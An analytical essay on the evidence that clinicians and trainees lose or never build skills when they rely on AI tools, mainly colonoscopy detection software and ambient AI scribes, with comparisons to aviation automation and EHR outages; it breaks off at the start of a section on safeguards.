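Doctors correct a machine using skills they learned by working without one. If they lost those skills, they would be less able to catch the machine's errors or cope when it fails. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey recorded their concerns rather than any change in skill. The most direct clinical data on skill loss come from colonoscopy, where software helps doctors find growths in the bowel, a visual detection task very different from writing a note.

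### What would show a loss of skill

To test whether clinicians lose skill by using a machine, researchers have to measure how well they perform without it, before and after they start using it. Researchers also have to subtract changes that affected everyone, as the five-centre study of scribes did, by comparing users with similar clinicians who never used the machine. If unassisted detection fell by six percentage points among users and four among non-users, the machine would account for only two of the six points.

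A fall in performance could also reflect a change of habit. A doctor who has stopped looking as carefully can start again when reminded, but one who has lost the skill performs poorly even when trying hard. Retesting the same doctors after a reminder, or after some weeks without the machine, would help to distinguish the two.

None of the three main colonoscopy studies had a comparison group that never used AI.

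### Four centres in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The aim is often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

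*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The paper compares examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

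The clinicians found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a machine's support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called the Budzyń study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

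The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that tired or hurried doctors might find less. But the total workload may have grown less than this count, which included only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and Budzyń and colleagues explain that this let the centres take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. Some of the increase therefore replaced screening work.

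The suspension raises a different problem, because the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could adjust for this only partly, because they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but its median age was three years lower, which would make adenomas less likely.

The detection rate on AI-on days is a further reason for doubt. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by a relative 20% or so. An increase of that size would take 28.4% to about 34%, and 22.4% to about 27%, which is much closer to the 25.3% they observed on AI-on days. So whatever lowered detection probably lowered it on AI-on days too. Deskilling could do that, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into view, but so could a change in the patients.

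The fall was also very uneven. The paper gives each centre's results for the first period and for both periods together, and subtraction gives the second period:

| Centre | Before AI | AI-off days afterwards | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
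| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest, perhaps because they had more skill to lose. Or they may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal (regression to the mean), a possibility Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A similar pattern appears among the endoscopists. The five women, who did about a quarter of the examinations, started with a higher detection rate than the 14 men and fell further, from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. Measured against each group's earlier rate, about two thirds of the missing detections were in the women's examinations, so a few people may have produced most of the result.

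The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study lacked data on withdrawal time, which is roughly how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel. If doctors withdrew the camera faster in the second period, whether because of AI or because they had more patients to see, that alone might explain the fall. Zhou also doubted that the result would apply in the United States, where the target for adenoma detection is 35%.

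Osmani thought three months was very short for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. That explanation seems right only if their performance really fell, and even then any harm to patients is uncertain.

The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, in the second period as in the first (0.063 and 0.062 per examination). They found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. If they did miss adenomas, most were probably small.

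But the study may understate the loss, because it did not count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and can also become cancerous. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions. They also described their work as generating a hypothesis that is still unsettled.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the results more favourably. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts, which they called skill reallocation. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. This is plausible, but better exposure should increase detections on days when the AI is on, and the Polish detection rate on those days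 was no higher than before the software was introduced.

If the deskilling is real, it could also weaken the evidence in favour of AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors who had got used to AI did the comparison examinations without it. Zhou replied that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

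### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reached the opposite conclusion. One Japanese centre installed AI detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. The study excluded examinations by novices.

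The researchers tracked adenoma detection over time with cumulative summation, a running score. In its simplest form, each examination adds 1 − *p* to the score if the doctor finds an adenoma and subtracts *p* if not, where *p* is the expected detection rate. The score stays roughly level while a doctor performs as expected and rises when the doctor does better.

Endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI software was introduced later improved both with and without it. Those who had started below 25% improved only with the software, but did not get worse without it.

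The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't show that the software caused the improvement or that it did no harm. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and a larger gain from experience could hide a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, noted that the research team included developers of the software.

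A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports from the paper's supplementary data that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That might explain some missed adenomas, but an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook. It seems at least as likely that, despite the matching, more of the patients with cancer went to the rooms without AI. The letter argues that such consistent differences are unlikely to be chance, but they could still come from a difference between the patients.

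### Taking the software away in Norway

Endoscopists in Poland and Japan kept using AI for some of their patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed it altogether in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, that looked 5 mm or larger.

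| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they seem to have learned little from it. Their rate after its removal, 36.3%, was higher than at the start almost entirely because of who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If each of the seven doctors had kept their first-phase rate, the group's last-phase rate would still have been 35.8%.

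Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed no deskilling, but for the experienced doctors the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of these six doctors got worse and three got better. The less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last phases and might have been expected to improve, so an unchanged rate could conceal a modest harm.

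The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and its sound signal annoyed several users. Doctors who ignored the software would have kept practising the search themselves, so they would have been unlikely to lose the skill.

### Why the three results differ

The Norwegian team, which includes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, thinks timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians did about 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a dip in the first 20 would hardly show. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection did not fall.

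The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure ignored polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. The Norwegian and Polish results could both be correct if using AI makes doctors miss only the smallest growths. This doesn't explain the Japanese result either, because that study counted small adenomas too.

The Polish and Japanese studies differ most clearly in duration. Detection might dip in the first months with a new tool and recover later, in which case three months of data would show a loss and three years would not. The studies also differ on strong performers, with detection falling most at the best Polish centres but improving among the best Japanese endoscopists. Regression to the mean could produce the Polish pattern without any loss of skill, but it would work against the improvement seen in Japan.

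A combination of different patients and chance may be the simplest explanation for the fall in Poland. Sánchez judged that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss is. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials. If half the doctors in such a trial began without AI, they would serve as the missing comparison group during the first period.

### What the eyes do

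An eye-tracking experiment suggests how AI could change the way doctors search for polyps. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, about half of them novices. Everyone watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the polyp-detection software's boxes on screen and once without.

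Viewers' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm per video with the boxes and 249 cm without them. In videos without polyps, the boxes were associated with a fall from 369 cm to 330 cm, or about 11%. Troya and colleagues thought viewers were waiting for a box to appear. The software detected polyps much faster than viewers did, but viewers did not find more polyps, or find them faster, when they used it. With the software, viewers also mistook normal bowel for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

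Budzyń and colleagues cite this experiment to support their explanation, but it measured where people looked while the software was on. People who search less with the software's help may still search normally without it.

Shorter eye travel is not necessarily worse, either. A doctor whose eyes travel less might be searching more carefully or neglecting the edges of the screen, and total distance can't distinguish the two because it measures neither speed nor direction. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that slow eye movements predicted finding adenomas, because a gaze that jumps across the screen can miss a small growth. In a randomised trial described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, endoscopists whose gaze was guided towards the edges of the screen found adenomas in 53.3%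 of patients, against 39.2% for the control group.

### What fades in pilots

Aviation has used automation for longer than medicine has, and pilots' skills are easier to test because researchers can switch the automation off in a simulator. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hörmann as evidence that automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. In that study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

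In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

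The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Haslbeck and Hörmann measured small deviations from an ideal path, and a pilot can become less precise while still flying acceptably. Neither study tested the same pilots before they used automation, so neither meets the standard for showing deskilling. Long-haul pilots practise less partly because they land less often, regardless of how much they use the autopilot, and some of Casner's pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

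Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. This suggests people who actively follow what a machine is doing may keep more of the skill than people who just let it run, although pilots who are good at these tasks may find them more interesting.

If the same division holds for clinical notes, doctors who use a scribe would still be able to type or dictate, but they would be more likely to lose the ability to hold a patient's story in mind, decide what belongs in the note and notice that something is missing. This is an analogy with flying, and it is imperfect because a doctor with a scribe still asks the questions.

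### Has anyone tested note-writing?

No published study appears to have measured whether clinicians write worse notes on their own after using an AI scribe. Evaluations of scribes compare their drafts with human notes or measure the time they save. The Toronto doctors who felt they remembered patients less well were describing the effect of not writing those patients' notes, not a loss of the ability to write them.

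Researchers could test this without much difficulty by asking doctors to write notes from recorded visits before they get a scribe and again a year later, and asking doctors without a scribe to do the same. Raters who didn't know the author or the date would score the notes. Much of the method exists, because the Veterans Health Administration has already used recorded visits and blinded raters to compare clinicians with scribes.

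Researchers could also look for signs of skill loss in notes that hospitals already hold. Most clinicians with a scribe still write some notes themselves. Researchers could compare these with notes the same clinicians wrote before they had a scribe, using colleagues without one as the comparison group. But clinicians choose when to use the scribe. If they write their own notes mainly for simple visits, or for very delicate ones, the notes will differ for reasons unrelated to skill.

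This continuing practice also makes a large loss of skill unlikely so far. In the five-centre American study, most clinicians with a scribe used it in fewer than half of their visits, so they still wrote most of their notes without it. The risk will grow if scribes are used in nearly every visit.

### Back to paper

When an EHR fails, clinicians have to work without it at a few minutes' notice. These outages are the nearest thing to a natural test of unassisted record-keeping, but they are a poor test because, besides help with writing, staff lose old notes, test results, allergy warnings and the barcode scanners that check a drug against the patient's wristband.

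Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an incident during an outage. Nearly half (37) involved laboratory orders or results, and 11 involved medication. The reports commonly involved problems with identifying the right patient and passing on clinical information. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed the hospital's procedures for outages or had none to follow. The procedures worked as intended in 21.

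These reports can't show how often outages cause harm, because staff file them voluntarily and are probably too busy to do so during an outage. They also contain little evidence about whether anyone had forgotten how to write a note. A blood result that reaches the wrong ward is mainly a failure of communication. The missing or neglected procedures are closer to a lack of practice, but by the whole hospital rather than an individual.

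Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, can extend an outage from hours to weeks. In May 2024 an attack on Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, put staff back on paper for up to five weeks. *Cyberattack Led to Harrowing Lapses at Ascension Hospitals, Clinicians Say* (KFF Health News, 2024) described two near misses in Kansas. A nurse in a neonatal unit almost gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Another nurse, in intensive care, almost gave a patient the wrong drug without a scanner to check it. Both noticed in time, so their judgement was evidently still working.

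Attacks of this kind probably increase patient deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that, for older Americans already in hospital when an attack began, the risk of dying there rose from about three in 100 to four in 100. Lost scans, delayed results and diverted staff could all contribute, and the study can't separate their effects from those of unfamiliarity with paper records.

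Most American hospitals gave up paper charts in the early 2010s, so a nurse who qualified in 2018 may never have used one. Any difficulty that nurse has with paper charts during an outage comes from never having learned to use them, while an older colleague may have learned and forgotten. The outage reports don't compare staff by when they trained, so researchers can't use them to separate the two causes.

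An outage that affected only the scribe would be a much better test, because doctors would lose the draft but still have the old notes, results and warnings. Researchers could compare the notes from that day with notes the same doctors wrote before they had a scribe, although a sudden outage would also make everyone hurry.

Some lost skills may not be worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, better technology let surgeons treat many of those complications without opening it. By the same reasoning, hospitals could let paper-charting skills lapse if their computers became reliable enough, but the ransomware attacks suggest they are not. The judgement that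 goes into writing a note is harder to give up, because a doctor needs it to check the scribe's draft even when every system is working.

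## What do trainees miss when they edit notes instead of writing them?

Before AI scribes arrived, experienced doctors had already developed the judgement needed to check a draft note. Medical students and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) have to develop it at work, and many of their teachers think they do so partly by writing notes. If the teachers are right, trainees who start out editing AI drafts may never become good at checking them. There is little evidence on this, but what exists concerns documentation directly.

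### Writing as a way of working out a case

A clinician writing a note has to decide what to keep, which problem to put first and how to justify the plan, and each choice depends on a guess about what is wrong with the patient. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will want to record whether the pain spreads to the arm, and may realise while writing that they never asked. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call the note "a cognitive artifact that supports clinical reasoning", because clinicians form and test hypotheses as they summarise.

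*Documentation as composing* (Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt, 2022) provides the most detailed observations. In two Ontario hospitals, a medical student shadowed 21 trainees on internal medicine teams for more than 110 hours and asked them what they were thinking as they prepared notes. Trainees often noticed gaps in their work as they wrote. One student was entering her findings when she realised she had not done a full neurological examination and would have to go back to the patient. A first-year resident copying out nine medicines stopped after the seventh, wondered aloud why the patient was taking one of them, and searched an older note for the reason.

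On another shift, the same resident wrote "Weakness" at the top of a patient's problem list and paused. The patient blamed her prescribed Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, but he couldn't convince himself that it was the cause. He wrote two questions beside the problem, worked through five more problems in the same way, then looked up her laboratory results and debated whether to order more tests.

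Bowker and colleagues found that trainees who put less effort into their notes before discussing a case with a senior colleague tended to have a poorer discussion, in which the senior told them what to think or do. Skipping the writing might explain this, but weaker trainees may also write less and need more direction. The study had no comparison group that didn't write, and the researchers inferred some of the trainees' thinking from what they did.

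They also saw junior trainees put something under every heading without trying to make sense of it, so writing a note doesn't guarantee thought. Trainees also needed to write less as they gained experience. One third-year resident recalled writing out every note in full before dictating it when residency began. By the end of the first year, the resident did this for 20% to 30% of notes, and now does it for 1% to 2%. Senior residents said they could not have reached that point without the earlier writing. Bowker and colleagues therefore advise against scribes for all but the most advanced trainees, though the residents' beliefs about how they learned don't show that the writing was necessary.

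### A draft with every fact right

Raka and colleagues point out that a note can be factually correct and still misrepresent the doctor's reasoning, by giving facts the wrong weight or putting them in a misleading order. An invented case, loosely based on the Ontario patient, shows how.

A 72-year-old woman tells a resident that she has felt weak for two weeks. She says she has slept badly and eaten little since her husband died in the spring. She started warfarin six weeks ago and blames it for the weakness. Near the end of the visit, she mentions that her stools have been black for five days. She doesn't take iron tablets, which can turn stools black. The resident tells her she may be bleeding from the gut, orders a same-day blood count and clotting test, and offers bereavement support.

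| Part of the note | AI draft | Note that follows the resident's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| History | Two weeks of weakness. Sleeping badly and eating little since her husband's death. Started warfarin six weeks ago and blames it. No iron tablets. Black stools for five days. | Two weeks of weakness and five days of black stools, six weeks after starting warfarin. No iron tablets. Blames the warfarin. Also sleeping badly and eating little since her husband's death. |
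| Assessment | 1. Bereavement, with poor sleep and appetite. 2. Weakness. 3. Black stools, possible bleeding. | 1. Weakness, possibly from bleeding in the gut while on warfarin. 2. Bereavement, with poor sleep and appetite. |
| Plan | Bereavement support. Blood count and clotting test today. | Blood count and clotting test today, to look for bleeding. Bereavement support. |

An editor who checks the draft line by line against the conversation will find nothing to correct, since it even follows the order in which the patient spoke. But the editor has to notice that the black stools change the meaning of the other facts. Warfarin matters because it makes bleeding more dangerous, whether or not the patient is right to blame it. She isn't taking iron tablets, which would have been a harmless explanation for the stools. The blood count is an urgent test for bleeding, but in the draft it looks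 like a routine check on a grieving woman who isn't eating. A colleague who reads that draft in the evening, beside a slightly low blood count, might attribute the result to poor diet.

This resident made the connection during the visit and only has to put it back in the note. A trainee who had ordered the tests out of habit would get little help from the draft, which looks finished. Writing the note from scratch would have forced that trainee to choose which problem to list first and give a reason for the tests. Doing so might have led the trainee to the connection, although the trainees in Ontario who just filled in the headings would probably still have missed it.

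### Does the argument hold up?

Raka and colleagues cite the generation effect, which Slamecka and Graf described in 1978, as experimental support. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. In a typical experiment, someone who sees "hot" and the letter "c" and has to supply the opposite is later more likely to remember "cold" than someone who read both words.

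A doctor editing a draft has done more than the person who only reads, however. The doctor has already chosen the questions, examined the patient and usually named a diagnosis, all of which involve producing information. The experiments also measured memory for the words themselves. Their results may help to explain why some doctors in Toronto felt that they remembered patients less well with a scribe, but the experiments didn't test whether writing one patient's note makes a trainee reason better about the next patient, as teachers hope.

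An essay-writing experiment provides somewhat closer evidence. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes a study by Kosmyna and others in which using a language model impaired people's recall and reduced their brain engagement. The term "cognitive debt", for the possible long-term harm, comes from this study. But the essay writers were not documenting a conversation they had just led, so they had less to remember apart from the text.

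Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite Y-KNOT, a Korean project that used AI to draft hospital documents. Experts rated most of the drafts positively but judged that about one in six preanaesthetic assessments, which review a patient's risks before an operation, would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. This is a reason to worry about anyone who relies on such a draft, but it doesn't show that doctors reason worse because they didn't write the assessment themselves. A poor assessment by a hurried colleague could mislead the anaesthetist in the same way.

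The argument also assumes that trainees without a scribe compose their notes, and many don't. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) lists dictation, templates and copying and pasting among earlier changes in how doctors produce notes. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, a nurse complains that doctors' notes sometimes "have too much copy and paste". A trainee who would otherwise paste in yesterday's assessment loses little by using a scribe.

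Chen and colleagues think AI differs from earlier tools because it can take over the thinking as well as the writing. A draft that selects the facts and words the assessment does both, but a trainee who pastes in a colleague's assessment also skips the thinking, so the main difference may be how often this happens. A template still leaves blanks for the trainee to fill, whereas an AI scribe can produce a complete new note for every visit.

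Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, warn against equating typing with reasoning. Less clerical work could leave more attention for listening and thinking about the diagnosis. They fear that trainees could lose practice in pulling information together, stating a provisional view and spotting what is missing. A trainee could do this aloud with a supervisor, and might learn more from that than from typing alone at the end of the day.

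Residents in the five-centre American study saved about seven times as much time as the average clinician with a scribe, so they would have plenty of time for it. An intensive care doctor in the interview study hoped to spend the time saved on "care and teaching", but nobody knows whether that happens. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026), which lists the scribe company Suki among its affiliations, found no published study of whether residents build better relationships with patients when a scribe relieves them of documentation. A hospital could instead use the time to give each resident more patients.

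Teachers had similar fears about calculators in the 1960s. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, those fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The editorial reports doubts about the comparison, because AI is starting to do work involving judgement and interpretation, which calculators did not do. The comparison seems fair when scribes take over typing and formatting, but much weaker when they decide that the black stools belong in the first line.

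### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Raka and colleagues summarise three risks that AI poses to trainees, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguished in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In deskilling, over-reliance on AI erodes reasoning abilities a trainee already has. In never-skilling, the trainee fails to develop essential abilities. In mis-skilling, the trainee unconsciously adopts the AI's errors and biases. For example, a resident who has read hundreds of drafts that omit how long a symptom has lasted might start to omit it too, even when writing without AI.

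Researchers would need a different test for each risk. A before-and-after comparison like those in the colonoscopy studies would miss never-skilling, because a skill that never developed can't decline. A trainee's notes might improve every year and still be worse than if the trainee had learned by writing them. Researchers would instead have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it. To find mis-skilling, they would look for the software's characteristic mistakes in notes that trainees wrote alone.

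Ke and colleagues (2026) examined never-skilling in *Nature Medicine*. Their paper is a proposal about AI tools for diagnostic reasoning, so it applies to scribes mainly where a draft words the assessment. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports on this work and the wider worry that students will never develop critical thinking skills. Cottingham describes three processes:

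- competency acquisition failure, in which AI supplies the answers and the student never has to develop the reasoning
- calibration deficit, in which the learner doesn't know when to trust an output and when to verify it
- metacognitive erosion, in which students can't step back to monitor their own reasoning and recognise uncertainty

These processes could reinforce one another. A student who can't work out why the woman on warfarin needs a blood test can't judge whether the draft explains it well, so they can't learn when to trust drafts. If they also don't recognise this uncertainty, they won't ask a supervisor. Never-skilling could plausibly develop this way, but that isn't evidence that scribes cause it.

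Some writers consider never-skilling and mis-skilling more serious than deskilling for younger clinicians. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, cites growing evidence that people learn less deeply with AI tools than when they direct their own study. That evidence may not apply to editing notes, because studying a subject with a chatbot differs from correcting a note about a patient one has just examined.

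### What the trainee pilots measured

Yale researchers gave 47 trainees an ambient AI scribe (Wright and Kanaparthy, 2025, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden*). After two months, the trainees' average score on a standard workload questionnaire had fallen from 56.3 to 43.3, and 91.5% had adopted the tool. Raka and colleagues note that the Yale team called for research on how scribes affect trainees' learning.

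A lower workload score could be good or bad for learning. Some of the effort of writing a note is wasted, such as hunting for the right box on a screen. Other effort is what educators call a desirable difficulty, a struggle that helps people learn, such as deciding which of six problems explains the others. The average score doesn't distinguish between the two, so a fall of 13 points with the scribe might mean that trainees had more capacity left for reasoning or that they were doing less of it.

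In family medicine, another pilot found that a scribe saved residents more than two hours of documentation a week without increasing burnout. Responding in the letter *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, Rehman (2026) points out that the pilot evaluated efficiency but not whether residents could document competently.

In *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education*, Abernethy, Shah and colleagues (2026) drew on the experience of 48 internal medicine residents and their teachers in a pilot at Johns Hopkins. They worried that trainees could become "passive editors rather than active authors of care" and proposed seven guardrails, each linked to the core competencies that American residency programmes must teach. Among other things, they recommended that residents master note-writing before using a scribe, edit every draft, and learn to spot invented content and biased language. They also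 recommended that teachers use the transcripts to give more realistic feedback.

The 48 residents produced nearly 1,000 notes with the scribe over six months, or about 21 each, less than one a week. They must have written most of their notes without it. The researchers didn't test the residents' reasoning, but such light use would probably have had little effect on it.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing what trainees do with a draft. All 104 first-year medical students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. AI software then wrote a note from the recording, and 47 volunteers revised their own notes after reading it. Fourth-year students scored both versions on ten elements, from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which.

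Scores for nine of the ten elements hardly changed. The average score for the chief complaint, the line that gives the patient's reason for coming, fell from 69.1 to 59.6 (P = 0.05). The scoring required this line to include how long the symptom had lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes included it. Some students had probably replaced a fuller line of their own with the AI's shorter one. The drop could also be due to chance. If the ten comparisons were independent and nothing had really changed, there would still be about a 40% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one result this strong.

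If the fall was real, these students accepted missing content even though they had written the note themselves and could compare the two versions. Mis-skilling would mean that they also left durations out of later notes they wrote alone, but nobody checked for this. Many students did read the AI notes critically. More than half (26 of 47) agreed that theirs left out important details, and ten thought that regular use might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

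Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved after seeing the AI note, while two thirds of the highest scorers got worse. The note may have helped the weaker students, but regression to the mean may explain much of both changes. Talwalkar and colleagues think the note may have had so little effect overall because the students had already selected and arranged the facts before they saw it. In a clinic the draft comes first, so this study can't show how students would do there.

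Raka and colleagues reported in October 2026 that no study had measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate, whether trainees catch errors in drafts, or whether they keep the reasoning that writing notes used to build. None appears to have been published since. The nearest evidence is Lyell's prescribing experiment, in which most of the medical students followed false alerts. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* after a simulated ward round said, "You need to go back and review everything", but Lyell's students had received similar advice and most still followed the false alerts.

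Researchers could fill the gap by randomly assigning new residents either to write their own notes or to edit drafts for several months. All the residents would then write notes on the same recorded visits without help and correct the same drafts containing planted errors. Both tasks are necessary because residents who edited drafts might be better at correcting them but worse at writing notes. Shafazand and colleagues have called for randomised trials across several centres that measure clinical reasoning as well as the quality of the notes.

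### Four skills for reviewing a draft

Raka and colleagues argue that reviewing a draft is a clinical skill that schools can teach and assess like any other. They divide it into four competencies and match each to one of Abdulnour's risks.

| Competency | What the trainee must do | Proposed exercise | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Find and correct false, missing, invented or misattributed content | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit | Never-skilling |
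| Clinical reconciliation | Judge whether the draft reflects the priorities and reasoning of the visit | Correct a draft with true facts in the wrong order, and justify the changes | Never-skilling |
| Independent generation | Write a sound note without AI | Write a full note at intervals with the AI switched off | Deskilling |
| Trust calibration | Rely on drafts according to how well the software handles that kind of visit | Use, edit or override drafts from easy and difficult visits, then compare confidence with the errors caught | Mis-skilling |

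The warfarin draft calls for clinical reconciliation. A student could get full marks for error detection and still sign the draft, so a course that taught only fact-checking would leave out the harder skill. Raka and colleagues would teach error detection before students work on the wards and reconciliation later, because students can't judge whether a note has its priorities right until they know what matters clinically.

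The match between trust calibration and mis-skilling is less convincing. A resident who knows exactly how often drafts leave out the duration of a symptom, and corrects it every time, might never pick up that habit but still absorb the software's way of ordering a history, because that order contains no single mistake to correct. Exercises that compare a trainee's confidence with the number of errors caught wouldn't reveal this. A teacher would have to read notes the resident wrote without AI.

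Medical schools have barely begun to teach any of these skills. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues searched the public materials of the 25 American medical schools with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Thirteen showed some interest in teaching about AI and two had made it part of the core curriculum, but the search found no course that explicitly covered ambient scribes. Some schools may teach the subject without publicising it. Schools were also slow to adapt to EHRs. Most restricted students' access at first, and years later a review still found critical gaps in training.

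The four competencies don't include learning to write notes. Raka and colleagues assume trainees have already learned this, and say the early stages of training should consist mostly of writing. They don't say when trainees should start using a scribe or how a teacher would know they were ready. The answer may depend on the patient as well as the trainee's year. The third-year resident in Ontario had almost stopped writing notes out before dictating them, but still sometimes did so for a complicated case.

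## Which safeguards have been tested, and do they work?

Hospitals that use ambient AI scribes rely mainly on clinicians to read each draft before sign-off. Researchers and designers have suggested about ten other safeguards, from links back to the recording to deliberately planted errors. They appear to have measured the effect on errors in real records for only two safeguards, clinician review and an automated checker for radiology reports. The evidence for most of the others comes from tests with non-clinicians or artificial records, and a few are only proposals.

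### Review before sign-off

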